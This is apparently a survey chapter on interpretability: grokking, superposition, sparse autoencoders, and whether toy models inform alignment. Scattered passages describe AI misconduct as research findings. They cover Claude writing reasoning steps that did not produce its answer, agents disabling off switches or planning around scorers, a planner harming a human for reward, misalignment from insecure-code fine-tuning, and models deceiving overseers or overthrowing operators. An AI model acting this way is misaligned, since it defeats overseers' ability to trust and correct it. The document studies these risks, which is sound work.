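In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on all the rest.

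The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock, and adds by rotating. It uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn, and the network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. Its attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as

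cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up one wave per frequency:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 50 + 80 and c = 17, a + b − c is exactly 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. For any other answer the waves partly cancel. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each (the real network weights them slightly differently), three of the candidate answers score as follows:

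| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 would be almost indistinguishable from 17. The other frequencies rule it out.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with four kinds of evidence. The weights and activations repeat at regular intervals as the input numbers increase. The directions that the output layer reads from the MLP layer closely match the cosines and sines of the summed angles. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 fit a simple formula with a single frequency. Finally, the researchers edited the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, but removing everything else, which was slightly harmful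 noise, reduced its loss by 70%.

They also used the account to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training questions and much later suddenly learns to answer new ones. This network answered nearly all new questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. But when the researchers measured its performance using the five frequencies alone, they found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. Similar measures might give early warning of dangerous abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. This one, however, requires knowing the finished circuit in advance, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

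### Another algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention used the method above, which the paper calls Clock. Networks with constant attention weights used a method the paper calls Pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

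The direction of the midpoint from the center of the circle indicates the sum, but the midpoint gets close to the center when the numbers lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the exact center even though their sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. In one such network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

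Other networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza at once or used even more complex methods. Clock and Pizza networks can both answer correctly, so checking their answers wouldn't reveal which algorithm they use, which is a good reason to look inside them. Because networks trained on the same questions can learn different algorithms, an explanation verified in one may fail in another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, explanations of that abstract algorithm may carry over between networks better than explanations of individual circuits.

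### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. Nobody had trained these models specifically to add, but they added pairs of numbers below 100 with 77% to 98% accuracy.

All three models represent a number as a position on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of 10, a model would add 6/10 of a turn to 9/10. The total is one and a half turns, which is the position for numbers ending in 5.

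To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem and replaced its vector for the first number with the one their formula predicts for a different number, such as 36. This raised the score of the answer that would be correct with the new number by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they inserted GPT-J's real vector for that number. They then traced the calculation and found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

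This is good evidence that something like the toy mechanism exists in models trained on ordinary text. But the account is less complete than the one for the toy network. In Nanda and colleagues' network, replacing parts with formulas barely hurt performance and sometimes improved it. In GPT-J, replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real values. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated the equivalent step either. On three of five other numerical tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same vectors. Models that split numbers into single digits must need additional steps.

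In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied addition without looking for a particular algorithm. They built a replacement model that swaps the MLP layers for more interpretable components. These components are related to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate features that overlap in superposition. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph showing which components influenced which others on the way to the answer.

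*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. According to a blog review of the paper, the model adds with learned shortcuts that resemble a memorized table. For example, one component responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favors answers ending in 5. This may be compatible with the helix, since the circle of 10 contains exactly the information such a table needs. But the two studies examined different models with different tools, and neither shows that all language models add the same way.

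Tracing can also test a model's explanation of its own work. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a math problem for which Claude started with the number the calculation should end with, then found steps that led to it. Someone reading only the written steps would have thought they produced the answer. The main weakness of tracing is that the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so researchers have to confirm the findings by intervening on the original.

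### From one prompt to a whole network

A model may use different circuits for different prompts, even when the task is the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced how three small models complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". In GPT-2, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, it changed with minor differences in wording. When the researchers translated the sentences, the models reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them.

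The method could reliably describe in words 63% of these signals for GPT-2, 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but all are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Two kinds of mechanism therefore carried over from toy transformers, and so did a style of proof in which researchers propose an algorithm, replace part of the network with it, and check whether the behavior survives. The evidence comes from trials on large networks, including a commercial one. The complete account did not carry over, and it matters most for ruling things out. In the modular-addition network, removing everything outside the five frequencies showed that the network needed nothing else for the task. But knowing how GPT-J adds gives us almost no information about what else it does, so a similar explanation of a more capable model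 would not rule out a hidden goal.

A verified small network can be put inside a larger one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, checked every edge case of a small transformer that adds whole numbers, then built it into a larger model. The guarantee covers only the inserted part. It also requires a precise specification of the right output for every input, which exists for addition but not for most of what people ask a language model to do.

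## Toy models of superposition, 2022, and the sparse autoencoders built on them

Most neurons in the modular-addition network followed a formula with a single frequency, which made them easy to describe. Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning one neuron responds to several unrelated things, perhaps French text and football scores. A list of what each neuron responds to then explains very little.

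One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used toy models to show when and how this happens. The results suggested that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), might separate the overlapping features, and researchers have since trained SAEs on some of the largest language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys both the theory and its practical results.

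### Two features in one number

The toy network has to pass a list of features through a layer that is too narrow for them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, write it as

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f holds the values of the features, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Each value is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The weights W turn the features into a shorter list x, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. The same weights, a bias b and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, then try to recover the original values. Training lowers the error

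L = Σ ωᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)²

where ωᵢ is the importance that the researcher assigns to feature i.

In the smallest interesting case, two features share one number. Each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network can store x = f₁ − f₂, then read the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x):

| f₁ | f₂ | Stored number | First feature as read | Second feature as read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
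| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, with both readings off by 1. If the features are independent, that row occurs in a fraction p² of inputs, so the average error is 2p². The network could instead use the number for the first feature alone and always output 0 for the second, for an average error of p. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

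The ReLU is essential here. A linear estimate of the first feature that rises as x goes from 0 to 1 must fall by the same amount as x goes from 0 to −1, even though the feature is absent at −1 and nearly always absent at 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

### Pentagons, and the change with sparsity

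Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and x is 0, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

When five features form a pentagon, an active feature produces a readout of 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative readouts but not the positive ones. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would also shrink the active feature's own readout from 1 to 0.69. Training has to balance these two errors.

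Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with different levels of sparsity and importance. When features were common, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. As features became rarer, it began to fit more of them into shared dimensions. The trained networks arranged them in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. One can measure a feature's share of the space by dividing its squared overlap with itself by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features. In the pentagon this gives

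1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4

so five features use up exactly two dimensions. The shares can never add up to more dimensions than the layer has.

Adam Scherlis and colleagues solved a simpler version of the model exactly. In it, sharing is optimal for features of middling importance if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much rare large values dominate. A feature that is active with probability p, and normally distributed when active, has a kurtosis of 3/p, which is 30 when p = 0.1.

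### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network only has to reproduce its input, but a language model also has to compute new features from old ones. If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit showed in 2024 that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. They considered networks that report, for a chosen list of feature pairs, whether both features of each pair are present. At a fixed depth and numerical precision, an architecture of width m can handle only on the order of m²/log m pairs if it must be configurable for any such list. A network that always computes the same pairs may need less width.

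Kaarel Hänni and colleagues described a way to do such computations with shared neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. To check whether both inputs in a particular pair are on, one averages the neurons connected to both. Other inputs occasionally activate those neurons, but the average stays accurate if few inputs are on at once. The proof holds only for enormous networks because its width bound contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

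It is also unclear when training finds such solutions. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which looked like computation in superposition. In a 2026 follow-up, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an extra term that the network's design had accidentally added to the task, and found that the advantage disappeared without it.

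A third study, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, did get a network of this kind to share neurons between features, by penalizing the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or share neurons between them and miss both by 0.8. Dropping a feature gives the smaller total if errors are squared (1 versus 1.28), but sharing does if they are raised to the fourth power (0.82 versus 1). In the trained network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. The three papers have a senior author in common, so the group was correcting its own work, on a 50-neuron network whose task it had designed. Mistakes of this kind would be much harder to catch in a language model.

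### What the toy assumes

The toy model depends on several conditions that real networks may not meet.

- *The features are known.* The researcher supplies them and can check every readout. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features.
- *They are independent.* Real features often occur together. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions can be similar, so that the overlap helps instead of interfering.
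- *They are sparse.* Joshua Engels and colleagues think that language-model activations also contain a dense part, which no short list of active features would capture.
- *Each is a single direction.* Some features need more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, days and months lie on rings. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, moved activations around these rings and changed which day or month the model predicted.
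- *They are all in one layer.* A language model may build up a feature over several layers.

These conditions matter more for sparse autoencoders than for the idea of superposition, because most of them are built into the autoencoders' design.

### From the toy to the sparse autoencoder

The toy network squeezes many sparse features into a few numbers. An SAE tries to undo this by rewriting those numbers as a longer list that is mostly zeros. Training one takes four steps:

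1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, often hundreds of millions of tokens, and record the activations x at one layer.
2. Compute a much longer list of numbers, called latents: z = ReLU(Ux + b).
3. Rebuild the activations from them: x′ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary.
4. Adjust U, D, b and c by gradient descent to lower ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

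The first term of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second penalizes active latents, with weight λ. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which each latent is most active and writes a description of the latent.

An ideal SAE trained on activations from the pentagon would have five latents, one for each of the original directions. Results from compressed sensing, an older branch of mathematics, gave reason for optimism because they show that one can recover a sparse list from surprisingly few measurements. But those results assume that the directions are known, and an SAE has to learn them, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature.

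In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a single-layer language model. By 2024, Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Many latents in large SAEs are dead, meaning they never fire. Only about 12 million of the latents in Anthropic's SAE fired, and without countermeasures the share of dead latents can reach 90%. OpenAI reduced it to 7%, partly by giving dead latents a separate training task. It also replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents.

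Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, a project that used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. In the release, DeepMind warns that 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an algorithm suggested by a toy model, came into regular use among people who study large networks, but it is unclear how much they reveal about those networks. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from a readout that detects something to an account that predicts behavior it was not fitted to. A large network might not superpose its features. If it does, an SAE may still fail to find them, and the features it finds may not explain what the network does.

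### Evidence of superposition in large networks

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Two features can have perpendicular directions that each lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature. Victor Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can also make one neuron represent several features, even when there are more neurons than features.

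Reading more features out of a layer than it has dimensions would directly prove superposition. Doing so would require an agreed list of features, and Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network they surveyed, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

Some evidence on whether the toy models transfer comes from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. If a layer of width m holds many directions spread roughly evenly, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the interference. Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the part of the loss that depends on width should also halve. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91 instead of 1, which means doubling the width multiplies that part of the loss by 0.53. The match is close, but they treated each token as one feature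 and examined only the final weights, which score tokens. The layers that do most of the model's computation might behave differently.

Other evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the toy model, a small change can activate many overlapping directions at once, and their interference adds up at one readout. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Edward Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave an artificial network one dimension per class. The network's directions became perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This remedy requires knowing how many features there are.

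If superposition were the main cause of this weakness, training a network to resist attacks should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this with a measure based on SAEs. They take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and compute an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. F divided by the number of neurons measures superposition. On toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer.

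On image classifiers, training against attacks sometimes increased F while making the network more robust, contrary to the prediction. F rose on simple tasks with plenty of capacity and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable, but it does not seem to explain vulnerability in general. Any faults in the SAE used to compute F also affect its value.

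Large language models probably superpose features, since they have to represent far more things than they have dimensions. But this is an inference from what the models can do, and nobody has shown it by counting the features.

### Whether SAEs find the features

How many features a network can read at once depends on how many are active. If a single linear readout has to work for every possible combination of k active features, the required width grows roughly with k². Vompa shows that a width proportional to k is enough if the readout only has to work with high probability. For m features with random directions and no noise, it is enough that

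width ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the chance of exceeding it. With a million features, 20 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 3,060 dimensions, roughly the width of a layer in a language model with a few billion weights. Vompa also argues that an ordinary SAE, which computes its latents in one step, can find only features that a linear readout can reach. A transformer has many layers in which to refine its estimates, so it may use features packed too densely for the SAE.

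The formula assumes the directions are known, and learning them is harder. To test this on artificial data with directions they chose, Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents. Two common designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some features were much more common than others, these designs found 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most common features. But the TopK design found 99.9% in the setting where other designs found almost none. An SAE that reconstructs its input well may therefore have found nearly all the features or almost none.

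Games let researchers test SAEs on trained networks. A transformer that learns to predict chess moves has to keep track of the board, and the researchers know where every piece is. Adam Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs on how well their latents classified facts about the board. The best SAE scored 0.48, while simple linear classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11, so SAEs do recover some of what the trained transformer represents about the board, but they miss much of it.

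Some failures follow from the training objective, including feature splitting, in which several latents divide up a single feature. Dalili and Mahdavi explain it geometrically for features such as the ring of months. Two latents that can take positive and negative values could describe every point on a ring. But if only one latent may be active at a time and none can be negative, covering the ring to within 10% of its radius takes 32 latents, and covering it to within 1% takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the sparsity penalty favors extra latents even when more than one may be active.

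Their alternative uses small groups of directions instead of single ones. In Mistral-7B, one group captured the whole ring of months, which an ordinary SAE had split across a dozen main latents. The grouping also made the reconstruction less accurate.

Another failure is absorption. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", and if each has the value 1, the penalty is 2. If the direction of the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone, and the penalty is only 1. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short". David Chanin and colleagues found such a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. It looks reliable on the passages where it is most active, since those passages don't show the exception. If a latent for deception had a similar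 exception, monitoring it could miss the deception it was meant to catch. The Matryoshka SAE, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct activations on its own, cut the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05.

Results can also change with the random starting weights. In one comparison, 94% of an SAE's latents had a close counterpart in a second SAE trained from different starting weights. But SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's output learned different latents each time. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappear carry most of the useful information, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns.

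The most awkward result concerns the scores that researchers use when they have no known features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with part of the network frozen at its random starting values or kept close to them. These nearly matched normal SAEs:

| Test on a language model | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting when a latent is active from its written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
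| Detecting a named concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the output by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rest of each SAE was still trained, so these are not random networks. In a stricter test, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to change GPT-2's answer on sentences like the one in which Tom gives a book to Ann. An SAE with a frozen random dictionary did much worse than a fully trained one. The table shows that a good result on any of its three popular scores is poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's own features.

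These failures are not evidence against superposition itself. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption arises even with two perpendicular features, which are not in superposition.

### Whether the features explain behavior

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, so researchers began to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to detect named properties of a text under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced data, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but logistic regression on the raw activations, one of the simplest classifiers, did better on average under all four conditions.

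Steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations, went no better at first. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues scored several methods from 0 to 2 on whether the output mentioned a chosen concept while staying fluent and following the instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and a light form of fine-tuning scored 0.543. Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its SAE research.

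Part of this poor performance came from how the latents were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the steering test but selected latents using labeled examples instead of automatic descriptions. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, though still behind prompting. This is a fair defense of SAEs, but needing labels makes them somewhat less appealing, because someone with labeled examples could train a simple classifier or steering direction directly.

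The description of a single latent can help predict its effect on a model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for latents whose weights favor a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria, though that share depends on the thresholds they chose. They then removed such latents one at a time in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the expected token more than removing a similar latent without a coherent group. The roles of the other three-quarters are harder to describe, and some of these latents may steer the model's attention instead of favoring any token.

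A deeper problem is that SAEs learn to reproduce whatever varies most in a model's activations, which may not be what affects its behavior. Braun and colleagues found an SAE that devoted 593 latents to the area around one high-variance direction, even though disturbing that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two latents in that area.

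Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" in language models supports the same conclusion. For each token in the vocabulary, Wes Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations most affects the chance that the model produces that token, now or later. They split the activation vector for a concept into a combination of a few of these directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. In one task, replacing this combination with the one from a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%.

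An SAE could therefore rebuild an activation almost perfectly yet lose the part that matters most for the answer. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether this happens. Shi and colleagues know of no replication, and one would be difficult because the models are not public. The result is still a good reason to judge SAEs by how the model behaves when their reconstruction replaces the real activation.

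### What defenders can point to

The comparisons with simple baselines all start from a concept somebody has already named, but SAEs can also suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Adly Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to security flaws in code, flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. Artificially activating some of these latents changed the model's output in the way their descriptions suggested. These were selected successes, and nobody measured how reliably the latents would detect deception in practice. But a developer can't train a classifier for a problem they haven't thought of, so comparing SAEs with classifiers leaves out what may be SAEs' main advantage.

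Samuel Marks and colleagues provided the best-controlled example. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short texts, using data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then read descriptions of the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76% with the small model Pythia-70M, and from 18% to 50% with Gemma-2-2B. Switching off the same number of random latents made no difference. The person knew the task and what kind of shortcut to look for, but needed no examples in which gender did not predict profession. When training data contain an unwanted shortcut, people often know this much but lack such examples.

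A single latent can also show why a model gave a bad answer. According to an Anthropic update from November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers added a harmful purpose to the questions. Turning down one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%, so the information needed to answer was still in the model. The update does not report what else the change affected.

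Steering often has side effects, and SAEs seem to be better at detecting concepts than at controlling them. When Cassano and colleagues used SAEs to erase concepts from image generators, the latents located the concepts well, but changing the latents left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of the images. In one generator, using the latents only to find the affected parts of the image and then replacing those parts cut the rate from 57% to 16%.

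Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use the geometry of the toy model to explain why fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave elsewhere. They argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens those whose directions overlap with it. In several models, the data that caused misbehavior did involve features closer to harmful ones. When they removed the half of a mixed set of secure and insecure code that lay closest to features for toxic content, misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B fell from 87 to 57. This was better than removing examples at random and about as good as asking a language model to pick out the bad ones.

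## The dispute over whether toy results count as progress

One can read the history of sparse autoencoders as a success for toy models or as a warning about them. Alignment researchers are similarly divided about toy work in general.

### The case for starting small

Turning a problem into a toy model makes it precise. Utility indifference sounds reasonable in words, and researchers needed a formula to see that the agent would neglect its own shutdown mechanism. Claims about toy models are also easy to refute. Carey showed with a single small example, involving a sign error, that a robot's uncertainty about what people want doesn't guarantee that it will defer to them.

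Some dangers are hard to study safely at full scale. In July 2026 a test of hacking skills turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, whereas an agent that disables its off switch in a gridworld can't hurt anyone. A gridworld can also clear up the misunderstanding that dangerous behavior requires evil intentions. *AI Risk Demos* argues that nobody needs to ask about the agent's intentions, because its bad strategy predictably results from the most straightforward way to build it.

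Leike and colleagues argue that a method's failure in a simple gridworld is a bad sign, but this holds only if the gridworld contains everything the method needs. By 2022 some people in the field were advising against new safety work on gridworlds, because a gridworld can contain the problem but not the rich human feedback or detailed world knowledge that a solution may require. For example, people can tell a language model to ask before deleting files, but they can't give that instruction to an agent that is only a table of numbers.

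Defenders of toy results reply that a good solution should still work when the problem shrinks. This seems right for learning rules, since developers can run the same update in a gridworld and on a large network. It is less convincing for methods that rely on what a model has already learned, so failure in a gridworld is weak evidence against them.

### Whether a toy can surprise anyone

Critics also complain that people rarely learn anything from gridworlds, because someone who understands the rules of a small board can usually work out what a reward-maximizing agent will do without running it. The designer also puts in the problem that the method then removes, as in MONA's loan task. Success there is good evidence that MONA works as designed, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises when nobody has put it there.

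Surprises are more likely when the toy includes a trained network, because nobody programmed the network's behavior. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) use "toy model" for a simple behavior that is easy to train and score, even if the network that learns it is an ordinary language model. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on math solutions with boxed final answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift advice. In some versions, each solution came with an extra sentence.

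| Extra sentence in the training examples | Non-math answers in a box |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10.3% |
| The model always puts its final answer in a box | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| The question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The second row seemed easy to explain, since a model that has written that it boxes its answers would then box them to stay consistent. But a sentence that never mentions boxes also had a large effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Across all the irrelevant sentences they tried, the rate ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%.

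De la Fuente and Conmy also used small setups to isolate a cause. Earlier work with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in an unusual and often harmful way, suggested that fine-tuning on another model's writing can damage a model's general abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite the same set of responses. Training on the small model's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on hard science questions but taught the target behavior less strongly.

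The researchers then found a similar loss of accuracy in an existing alignment method for a model with 32 billion weights. Mixing in the larger model's own answers to unrelated questions prevented most of the loss. The toy helped rule out differences in content as the cause before they moved to the larger model, though the original idea didn't come from a toy.

### Problems that may appear only in highly capable systems

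In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that failing to align a sufficiently dangerous AI would kill everyone, so the solution has to work the first time, yet researchers can develop it only on weaker systems. For that work to help, they would have to foresee later problems, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arrive.

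Yudkowsky thinks toy settings can't faithfully reproduce some problems. He argues, for example, that an AI can only seriously consider overthrowing its operators once it expects to succeed. Researchers could build a toy imitation of that choice and train against it, but he expects this to produce "not-particularly-coherent local patches" that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

He also roughly guesses how many problems will appear late. Without better information, one might assume that about half of the other problems on the list would first appear after deliberate deception of overseers. Some current agents already plan around their scorers. If that is an early form of such deception, about half of the list may still be ahead. But this is a guess made for lack of evidence, so it's a poor basis for planning.

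Researchers can reproduce part of the worry on a board. *AI Risk Demos* describes a planner whose model of the world leaves out a human who could interfere. The planner seems safe and useful, but once its model includes the human, it may find that it can get more reward by crushing the human first. Researchers can therefore test whether a fix still works as an agent becomes more capable, though only for the behavior the board allows.

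Yudkowsky's objection applies both to toy models and to experiments on today's largest language models, as long as those language models are too weak to pose the danger he has in mind. Someone who accepts it should doubt most experimental alignment research.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, is more optimistic about evidence from existing networks. He argues that findings about neural networks have often held up despite large changes in the networks. Adversarial examples, discovered in 2013, affect every neural network built since, as far as he knows. Training on such examples has remained the main partial remedy.

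Steinhardt draws a comparison with biology. Some of the founders of molecular biology chose to study viruses that infect bacteria. Skeptics doubted that anything so simple could reveal much about complex organisms, but much of what the founders found did carry over. Steinhardt acknowledges that all living things share an ancestry, while neural networks do not. Another difference is that these biologists already knew a lot about humans, whereas aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

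Steinhardt's examples come from networks trained by gradient descent, so they make a stronger case for research on small transformers than for research on how ideal agents make decisions. He also accepts that nobody could rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than people. He hopes to steer training away from producing one, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will learn how in time.

### How something could happen and how it does happen

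Other sciences also use toy models, and philosophers have asked what these models can explain. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that it matters whether the model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and a single planet, for example, belongs to Newtonian mechanics. It ignores the other planets, but astronomers can use the theory to add them and calculate how much the orbit changes. The simple model can therefore help explain how the planet actually moves.

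Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory behind it. It is a kind of gridworld in which two groups of agents start in random places, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbors belong to its own group. After a few rounds the groups have separated, even if the agents would rather live in mixed neighborhoods. So segregation doesn't have to result from strongly racist attitudes.

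But the model can't explain why Chicago is segregated. It leaves out income and education, which may well matter, and we have no established theory of how to add them back. Reutlinger and colleagues call this a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how something could happen without establishing that it does happen that way.

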